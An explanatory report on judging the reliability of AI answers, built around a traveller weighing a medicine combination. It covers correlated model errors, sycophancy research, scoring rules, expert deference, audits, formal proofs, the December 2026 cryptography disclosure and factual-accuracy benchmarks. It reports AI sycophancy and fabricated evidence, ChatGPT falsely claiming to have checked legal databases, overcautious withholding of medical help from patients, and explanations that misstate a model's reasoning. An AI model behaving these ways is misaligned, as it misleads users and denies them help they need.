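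McGrew criticises the model because real witnesses are neither perfect nor random. Most try to tell the truth and sometimes fail, and their failures have causes. She prefers to start from the probability that the witness speaks truly this time. The split between perfect and random has some appeal for an AI system, which may know one answer and guess at the next. The assumption that its guesses split evenly is harder to defend. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 freely downloadable models to judge whether claims were true, and found a bias towards yes. In just over half of the pairs of models they compared, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%. If the traveller's system answers "safe" in 90% of its guesses, *a* is 0.9 and her credence should rise to 0.70 instead of 0.79.

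### Second opinions and copies

The traveller can ask a second system. If it also answers "safe", has the same error rates, and makes its errors independently of the first, she multiplies her odds by 9 again. Her odds rise from 27:7 to 243:7, and her credence from 0.79 to 0.97. Her trust in the first system also recovers, from 0.71 to 0.86.

If the second system only copied the first, then once the first had answered, the second was certain to give the same answer whether or not the medicines are safe. The copy's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her probability stays at 0.79. The same would apply if two websites had taken their advice from one leaflet.

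Asking the same system again falls between the two, assuming a randomiser guesses afresh each time. Two "safe" answers then have a probability of 0.85 if the medicines are safe and 0.05 if they are not, and her credence becomes 0.88. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report always helps in this model. They also find that it sometimes helps more when it comes from the same source. This happens when the source is probably unreliable and its guesses are rarely positive, because two positive reports are then good evidence that it isn't guessing.

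The assumption that each answer is a fresh guess fits language models badly. A model can repeat its mistakes, which makes its repeated answers closer to copies of one report than to independent reports. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which a model answered the same question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs. That answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs.

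Different models share mistakes too. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

For error rates of 10% and 5%, this gives 0.5% if the errors are independent. If the better model's errors are all shared by the other, it is 5%, ten times as many. In one set of measurements, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. We can put these figures into the traveller's case by assuming that errors on true claims are correlated to the same degree:

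| Where the second "safe" answer comes from | Her credence |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first answer | 0.79 |
| The same system, guessing afresh | 0.88 |
| Another system, correlation 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Another system, correlation 0.26 | 0.91 |
| A fully independent system | 0.97 |

A second system from a different company is a slightly better choice than one from the same company, but neither gets her near 0.97. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

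Asking more models adds little when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, no number of such models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate independent voters. (The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be differences of interpretation.) On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

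Even the average correlation between models can understate how often all the models in a large group are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models and found that every model got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

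Agreement between two sources should be stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagined two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22, or about 0.95. If it held a hundred, the probability is 2079/2080, because two mistaken witnesses would seldom pick the same wrong number. Laplace assumed that the witnesses had no secret agreement, but language models can make the same mistakes without one. If two models were as reliable as these witnesses but gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time when both were wrong, like the models tested on Colombian law, the probability with a hundred numbers would be only 0.96, hardly better than with two.

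### A system that tends to agree with the user

Some sources favour a particular answer. McGrew imagines a woman who announces the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets. Her brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to hurt her if she doesn't name it. She announces the true winner 85% of the time if his ticket wins and 75% of the time if it doesn't. When his ticket loses, 40% of her wrong announcements name it. The probability that the announced ticket won is 0.08 if she names ticket 1 and 0.83 if she names ticket 2.

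An AI system that tends to say what its user hopes to hear is in a similar position. Suppose the traveller types, "They're fine together, aren't they?", although she gives this only 0.3. The system agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and her credence should rise only to 0.40. (How strongly real systems lean this way is a matter for testing.)

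Disagreement from the same system is much stronger evidence than agreement. If she had suggested that the medicines were *unsafe*, it would have contradicted her 40% of the time if they were safe and 5% if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the answer "safe" should raise her probability that they are safe to 0.77. She can get stronger evidence by hiding which answer she hopes for or by arguing for the opposite one.

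A long conversation with a chatbot can mislead a user more than a single answer can. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who followed Bayes' rule perfectly. In each of 100 rounds, the user voiced an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot replied with one of two pieces of evidence, each of which had a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot chose between them at random. A sycophantic one gave whatever reply most supported the user's opinion, making up evidence if necessary. Among users who believed the chatbot was impartial, half became 99% confident of the wrong answer when it was sycophantic in every round, compared with almost none when it really was impartial.

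Chandra and colleagues then tried barring the chatbot from stating anything false and telling users that it might be sycophantic. Each remedy reduced the effect, but even the two together did not remove it. A truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to mention, and users find this harder to detect than made-up claims.

The title overstates how bad the result is for informed users. A Bayesian who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thinks possible. This limit follows from Bayesian updating and holds whatever the chatbot does. Most of the danger in the simulation therefore came from simulated users mistaking selected evidence for a fair sample.

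Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, isolated this mistake in a proof. Suppose a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis instead of from the world, and the user doesn't know it. The average belief across many users then does not change, so the group learns nothing, but each user sees one confirming example after another and grows surer of her own guess. In their experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1.

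### Scoring degrees of belief

All these calculations produce credences, and somebody who later learns the truth can score them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. It encourages honesty, because someone whose real credence is *p* but who reports *x* should expect a score of

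(*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *x* equals *p*.

The score also splits into calibration and resolution. To do this, we sort the claims into groups that received the same credence. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the credence given to a group of claims and the share of that group that was true. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share true in each group and the share true overall. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, and it does not depend on anyone's skill.

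The woman and the man each heard the same 100 claims, of which 70 were true. She gave credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and he gave 0.7 every time. A third listener separates true claims from false ones almost as well as she does, but he gives a credence of 1 to the 70 claims she thought likely and 0 to the other 30. He is wrong about 10 claims in each group. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three.

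| Listener | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0 | 0.062 | 0.148 |
| The man who always says 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| The man who is always certain | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.200 |

The third listener knows much more than the second, but he loses nearly all the benefit by being overconfident. A language model can do even worse. Ding asked GPT-4.1 the same questions repeatedly and treated the share of answers that agreed as a credence in the majority answer. On the science questions, this gave a Brier score of 0.42. Someone who knew nothing and gave every answer a credence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

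### Letting an expert's credences decide

A user might skip the arithmetic and adopt the system's credences as her own. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what she would have to think of an expert for this to make sense. Under the traditional principle, Reflection, she should adopt whatever credence the expert turns out to have.

Reflection fails for modest experts, who aren't sure that their own opinions are the ones to follow. If you learn that someone is the expert, you know something that she doubts, so you can't copy all her credences. Under a popular repair, New Reflection, you adopt the opinions she would have if she also learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deferring to experts who are reliably wrong. In their example, you are undecided between two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a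 credence of 0.2. She could work out the truth if she learned that she was the expert, so New Reflection allows you to defer to her, even though you would lose every time if you let her bet for you.

Under their own principle, which they call Value, you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather it were made using her credences than yours. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called Total Trust: if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*. For a single claim, if you learn that her credence is 0.9 or more, yours should also be 0.9 or more. A cautious expert can pass this test. If she gives 0.9 to one possibility whenever it is true and 0.8 to the other whenever that is true, her credences are too low, but she always favors the true possibility. A system fails if it is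 right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence or more.

Value is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate than you on every reasonable measure, provided the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as credences in claims. A better Brier score alone isn't enough, because it averages over decisions with different stakes, and a source may do well on average but badly at the stakes you face.

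Requiring deference in every decision is demanding. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The traveller needs to defer only on decisions that depend on whether medicines are safe together, but she still has to know how confident the system is, which she can't learn from a bare "yes", and she needs grounds to think that it isn't overconfident. The principle also compares the expert only with her own unaided judgment, not with a combination of the two.

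### When to act on a claim

The traveller finally has to swallow the tablet or leave it. Let G be what she gains by relying on the claim if it is true, and L what she loses by relying on it if it is false, both compared with not relying on it. If her credence is *p*, she should expect to gain *p*G − (1 − *p*)L. This is more than zero when

*p* > L/(L + G).

A person should act on a claim when the odds that it is true are better than L to G, where L is the loss if it is false and G is the gain if it is true. For example, a bet that wins 0.1 if a claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false is worth taking only above a credence of 0.9. Laplace applied the same reasoning to courts. He wrote that judges can never be certain of guilt, so they have to weigh the danger of convicting an innocent person against the danger of letting a guilty one go. He added that people naturally demand stronger proof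 for a death sentence than for a few months' detention.

Suppose a night's relief from fever is worth 1 to the traveller. If the medicines are not safe together, there is a 1 in 100 chance of a reaction 1,000 times as bad as the relief is good, and otherwise nothing happens, so L is 1,000/100, or 10. She should then take the tablet only if her credence is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At a credence of 0.79, she should not take it. If the worst outcome were a bad headache and L were 2, the threshold would be about 0.67, and she should take it.

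She knows G better than anyone, because it is her fever, but she rarely knows the other quantities. L depends on how the medicines interact, which is part of what she was asking. Her prior comes from one aunt. She would also need the system's error rates for safe pairs and for unsafe pairs, and she can't get them from a single accuracy figure. Estimating these rates from a record is also difficult. To use a second system, she would need to know how often the two are wrong together. To correct for flattery, she would need to know how often each system agrees with users who are mistaken.

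She can still work out how strong the evidence would have to be. With L at 10 she needs odds of 10 to 1, and she starts at 3 to 7, so she needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 23. One system with a ratio of 9 is not enough. Two such systems provide about 25, which is just enough, if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, but only about 20 if the correlation is 0.36. She can't measure that difference from a mountain village, so she should leave the tablet.

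Suppose instead she had learned from a reliable source that nine in ten such pairs are safe, and that her aunt's dizziness had another cause. She would start at odds of 9 to 1 and need a ratio of only 1.1, which even the flattering system provides. Moving her prior from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies her odds by 21, more than twice as much as the phone's answer does. If she has time for only one thing tonight, she should find out how often such pairs are dangerous rather than look for a better AI system.

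## Signs of reliability available to someone who cannot check the claim

The traveller needed error rates for her calculation, but nobody has given her any. She has only an answer on a screen, perhaps with a few links under it, and her memory of earlier answers. People have long judged strangers and websites on this kind of evidence. In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus (2025) lists five methods they use and argues that all of them fail with chatbots.

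His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which answered from its training alone. Many systems in 2026 can search the web, link to sources and decline to answer, which affects some of his conclusions more than others.

### Magnus's five methods

People believe some claims because they come from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can never be one, because it has a model of what people write and no separate model of what they write about. He considers a possible counterexample, a language model that formed an internal representation of the Othello board after being trained only on records of games. He replies that a general chatbot has also learned from arguments about the game's history and criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*, any of which can distort its choice of move. He also describes two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When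 one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

A system with search can consult sources. If the traveller's answer links to a medicines regulator's page, she can rely on the regulator's authority, and needs to know only that the page exists and supports the answer. She can confirm that it exists by opening the link, but whether it supports the answer can be much harder to judge. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* discusses older versions of three legal research tools that retrieved real documents and still gave fabricated or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test queries. A lawyer can dismiss an invented case if she can't find it, but to catch a real case cited for the wrong point, she has to read it, decide whether the passage is the court's ruling or a passing remark,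 and check that it is still good law. The traveller will find this easier if the regulator's page names both her medicines in one sentence.

Style is another familiar sign. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually picked up some physics along the way. Language models break this link because they learn to imitate expert prose whether or not the content is right. Search and citations haven't repaired it, and a neat row of links has itself become part of the style. (How far style sways readers is a matter for experiments.)

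A reader can also ask whether the claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of philosophy papers use, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis. But Magnus thinks this test can only count against a chatbot's claims. If a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little is at stake, that may be reason enough to believe it, but a chatbot gives no warning when it is only guessing.

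If a system declines to answer when its evidence is poor, then its choice to answer is some evidence that the claim is reliable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* gives the example of AVA-AI, which answers policy questions from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined 40–70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't very good. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could interpret a refusal that came with reasons as a judgment about the evidence.

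A system may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. The same paper describes IatroBench, a medical test that presented 22 clinical cases to five models, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The models gave more complete guidance when the question appeared to come from a physician, though the facts were the same. So if the only advice the traveller gets from her phone is to see a doctor, she can't tell whether the system lacks the answer or is withholding it.

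Magnus's next method, "calibration", is to test a source on things one already knows and then trust it on the rest. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ran out exactly where the tester's did. ChatGPT 3.5 could describe inductive risk, a much-discussed topic related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, pretty well. When Magnus asked about the thesis by itself, it replied that it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, it then produced several often terrible paragraphs about the thesis. A user who had tested it on inductive risk would have believed those paragraphs. The example is probably out of date, since a system with search might now find the right papers, but a system can still answer well on one topic and badly on a related one.

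The remaining method is to believe only what several sources agree on. Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, since models share mistakes. Magnus asks why someone who also consults better sources should use a chatbot at all. One reason is to find those sources. Finding the right page may take an hour and reading it a minute, so a chatbot that finds the page saves a user most of that time, even if she believes nothing else it tells her.

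Magnus allows that there may be other methods, and that people can combine these five, so he doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots cannot be trusted. He advises against trusting one without a reason you can explain clearly. A good test record would be such a reason. He doubts that a single accuracy figure could make sense, because accuracy varies with the system, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. But separate figures for narrower kinds of question could still make sense, if somebody keeps them up to date.

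### What a novice can use to choose between experts

Magnus's methods mostly start from what is on the screen. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), looked further afield. He imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she can use to judge between them. She might have five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
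- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Experts support their views mostly with statements that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The traveller cannot tell whether two medicines compete for the same liver enzyme, but she can look up whether a regulator issued a warning last month. She can also notice whether one expert in a debate rebuts every point while the other never manages a reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more, though he warns that quick and polished speakers may only be well coached.

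The traveller could set up such a debate by pasting one system's answer into another and asking for objections. She should be careful about declaring a winner. A person with a ready rebuttal has probably studied the question, but a language model can produce a fluent rebuttal of something true. The debate is more useful if it produces a statement she can look up.

Goldman shows that a second person's agreement with an expert adds nothing if that person is just as likely to follow the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. This holds even if the person follows the expert only 80% or 40% of the time. To add something, the second person must have reached the view by a separate route, or have examined the expert's reasons and been prepared to reject bad ones. David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof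 depends on an illegitimate assumption. The choice of whom to copy could itself be evidence. If a pharmacist takes all her answers from one handbook, a customer who has never heard of the handbook learns that it is probably a good one. An AI system that is good at choosing web pages could help its users in the same way.

Qualifications are weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for a person. An examiner can assume that a pharmacist who passes a 100-question exam also knows many related things, since people learn a subject in connected pieces, but a language model that passes the same exam may lack some of that knowledge. A developer's interests are an uncertain sign too, because a company that wants its users to come back has a reason to please them, which may not require telling them the truth. Track records look more promising, because testers can put thousands of questions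 to a system in a day.

### From checked answers to unchecked ones

Suppose testers draw 300 of a system's answers about combining medicines at random, check them all and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.049. A system that is wrong 1% of the time or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, and the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks:

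| Answers checked, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. A system could still be getting one answer in four wrong even if a user has checked ten of its answers and found them all correct.

The limit applies to an unchecked answer only if that answer is of the same kind as the checked ones. This is hard to judge because, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* notes, models may do impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on adjacent ones. Suppose that 5% of questions about combining medicines come from people with kidney disease, and that the system gets 15% of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall error rate is then 0.75%, and it has about a one in ten chance of passing the test of 300 with no errors. But only about 15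 of those 300 questions would have come from people with kidney disease, and 15 correct answers exclude only error rates above 18%, which is the limit that applies to the traveller if she has kidney disease.

The system may also have changed since the test. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because their developers can retrain or adjust them between conversations without telling anyone. He adds that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly denounced, it may have improved generally, or its developers may have fixed only that answer. Suppose the system's error rate was 1% when tested, and there is a one in ten chance that an update has since raised it to 10%. The traveller should then expect an error rate of 1.9%, and more tests of the old version would not lower it.

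It is hardest to infer a system's reliability on questions people can't check from its reliability on questions they can, because developers can reward correct answers only where they know them. If nobody can check half of a system's claims, the system could be right about all of the other half and still have an overall error rate anywhere from 0 to 50%.

When one person cannot check a claim, somebody else often can. Testers could collect real questions that travellers asked when they couldn't reach a pharmacist, draw 300 at random and have pharmacists check the system's answers. A traveller who can't check the answer to her own question would then know that it is the same kind of question as those the pharmacists checked. A system's statements about its own workings are much harder to test this way.

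### Learning that a source is reliable without trusting it first

The traveller learns of such a record mostly through testimony, which brings back the strict reductionist's problem of supporting testimony without relying on it. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, argues that people can do this by testing the reliability of testimony as a hypothesis rather than presuming it.

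In Shogenji's example, you hear that it is snowing in Maine. You can't go there, but you can check the roof of a southbound train for snow. You know that such trains usually come from Maine only because people have told you, so this test seems to presume that testimony is reliable. Shogenji avoids this by counting as evidence only that people said these things, not that they are true. If testimony is generally reliable, you should expect snow on the roof, and if it isn't, you have no particular reason to expect any.

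Let H be the hypothesis that testimony is generally reliable, T the fact that people made these reports, and N your sight of the snow. If

P(N | H and T) > P(N | T),

then it follows that

P(H | N and T) > P(H | T).

Suppose your credence in a hypothesis H is 0.5, and snow on the roof has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. Seeing the snow should raise your credence to 0.8. Shogenji thinks people get evidence like this all the time without noticing, whenever something they expected partly because of what others had said turns out to be true. Each case may add only a little, but there are very many of them.

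The traveller can learn about an AI system in the same way. It told her which bus to take, where to change and what the fare would be, and she reached the village on time with the money she expected to have left. This is evidence that the system is reliable about buses, whether or not she trusted it beforehand.

She learns much less from experience with medicines. In her earlier calculation, an unsafe pair caused a bad reaction only once in 100 times. If she takes both medicines and feels fine, that outcome was certain if the pair is safe and 99% probable if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. If 100 people took the pair without a bad reaction, the ratio would still be only about 2.7. Someone could use an AI system for years without coming to harm and still have almost no evidence that its advice on medicines was right.

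Shogenji also argues that anyone who understands what other people say already has evidence that they mostly speak the truth. A learner can work out that "amer" means bitter only if speakers tend to use the word when they taste something bitter. He applies the argument even to Martians, since we would have good grounds for believing them by the time we could interpret them. The argument does not extend to language models, because the traveller learned her language from people and would understand the sentences on her phone just as well if they were all false.

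### Checks that other people make

Auditors can find faults that no single user could see, such as a bias that a recruiter could not detect from one ranking. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* discusses an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan ran 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions through three language models of a kind that can rank candidates, changing only the names on the résumés. In 85% of the comparisons by race, the models favoured names associated with White people.

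Marchal and colleagues want developers and others to agree on a minimum level of competence for each field before a system is widely used in it. Experts would supervise the testing, set complex tasks and try to make the system fail. The tests would also track how the system handles new information, because a fixed list of questions goes out of date.

Such tests are only as reliable as their marking. In IatroBench, a language model acting as judge found no harm in 73% of the responses that a physician rated as harmful because they withheld help the patient needed. If a judge that misses 73% of errors finds none in 300 answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3.7%, compared with 1% for a judge that misses no errors. If the judge misses every error of a certain kind, its results give no evidence of how common that kind is, however many answers it checks.

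Marchal and colleagues also want AI systems to give an audit trail for their claims on request, setting out the evidence, the tools the system used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would make the conclusion false. The traveller might learn that the answer holds only for people with healthy kidneys, which she can check against what she knows of her own health. But Marchal and colleagues point out that current models may give a plausible explanation for an answer that they reached in some other way. A trail is therefore most useful where it cites a source outside the system, such as a published trial. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* holds that if a company keeps such details secret, nobody should present its system as trustworthy for high-stakes use without a substitute, such as an outside audit or a way for users to challenge the output.

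Provenance records can show where an answer came from. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI agents carry secure credentials, which might name their developer, the version of the model and its main training data, and that developers publicly log significant updates. The traveller could then check whether the version on her phone is the one the testers examined. But a genuine credential doesn't make an answer true, and Marchal and colleagues warn that people could misuse records of who made what for surveillance.

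Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors before anyone finds them. Suppose a company has to pay $1 million for every harmful error that a victim can prove. If victims can prove only one error in 100, each error costs the company $10,000 on average, so it has less reason to prevent them. For claims that nobody can check, the expected cost may be close to nothing. Liability therefore protects users least on the claims for which they have the least other evidence. It may also fall on the user, as it did in 2023, when a court fined lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

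Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its model Claude is meant to define the model's ethos. In a passage on how much independence an AI system should have, Anthropic writes that people usually trust a system's judgment as far as they have insight into its intentions and abilities, through "direct checks or their track record or both". The same standard makes sense for believing what AI systems say. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may turn out less trustworthy than the constitution describes. The document is good evidence of what the company was aiming for, but a user still needs checks and records to know how far it succeeded.

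### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes accept a claim without trusting its source. In a proof language such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can read. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a bad step whoever wrote it, so everyone should accept a proof that passes, even from an AI system with a terrible record.

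The reader now has to trust the checker. A bug in the checker's kernel could let a false theorem through, but the kernel is short enough for experts to study closely, and people can run the same proof through a second checker written by someone else. A reader who can't judge software still relies on those experts, but on a much narrower question than whether the theorem is true.

The reader also has to trust the formal statement. Suppose someone asks an AI system to write a program that sorts lists and to prove that it works. The system proves the theorem "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, because an empty list contains nothing out of order, so the proof can be valid even though the program is useless. A better statement would add that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Somebody who understands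 the subject has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and any extra assumptions, but these may fill only a page even when the proof fills thousands.

A proof like this could not settle the traveller's question. A checker could confirm that, if certain facts about the body are true, her medicines are safe together, but people have to establish those facts by experiment.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

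The public cannot examine the method behind some claims. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

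British officials had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms either, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

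How much this confirmation adds depends on whether the British would have said the same if the discovery had been mistaken, which is Goldman's question. Their cryptographers could have found an error if they worked through the method, but if the British only repeated what the Americans told them, their agreement is not independent evidence. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody examined the method, but he did not say who.

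Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the discovery is real before she hears the British confirm it. If the British examined it themselves, and would confirm a real discovery 95% of the time and a mistaken one 5% of the time, her confidence should rise to 99.4%. If they would have repeated the American view whatever it was, her confidence should stay at 90%. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, it should rise only to about 94%.

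Two competing companies reached similar results separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely. Both have an interest in seeming to have powerful models, but they are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Companies seldom take on work like that for show. The National Security Agency also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

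The claim that there is no immediate threat deserves less confidence than the claim that the weaknesses exist, because it depends on what other people have found or will soon find. The companies themselves point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Whitehouse also said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but nobody can confirm that prediction by working through the mathematics.

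Anthropic had published other cryptographic research on 30 November, describing a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Because that work is public, any cryptographer can look for mistakes in it or assess how much it matters. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the National Cyber Security Centre concluded within days that the work does not threaten post-quantum cryptography. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Claims about cryptography can earn trust in the same way, but only a few people have been able to test the withheld claims.

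A business can decide whether to replace its encryption early without being sure that the weaknesses matter. If waiting would cost 20 times as much as switching now in the case where they do matter, the business should switch whenever it thinks the chance of that is above 5%.

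## Tests of how often AI systems are right and whether they signal doubt

Testers can measure how often a model is right about ordinary facts by asking it thousands of questions with known answers. A reply of "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, and the results depend a good deal on how the testers count it.

### How a factual test works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models had to answer from memory, without searching the web, and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong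 answer.

Another model then marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" was partially correct and "28.0" was incorrect, while a model that said it wasn't certain without checking a source had not attempted the question. Two measures come from these counts:

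accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it either answered wrongly or declined. It is therefore different from the share of the model's answers that are false. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 30/50, or 60%, but only 30 of its 80 answers are wrong, or 37.5%.

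The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If this model learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate rises to 75%, even though it makes no new mistakes and a larger share of its answers is right.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and says it is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% sure of the other 50, of which 5 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, and a user could safely disregard the doubtful half. But if the marker ignores the percentages, the model's hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered every question it couldn't get right instead of declining. A choice between answering and declining shows only whether a model's confidence was above some level.

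### The results of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, at 79%.

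The leaderboard also gives a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. We used this score to work out the figures marked "about" below, which Artificial Analysis doesn't state in its summaries. The last column ignores partially correct answers.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
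| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | 59% | about 76–86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 96% |

The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers, and "high" is the top setting for Argon. The setting can make a large difference. On the current leaderboard, Carbon's hallucination rate is only 4% at medium effort. Someone using a model through an app may not know its effort setting.

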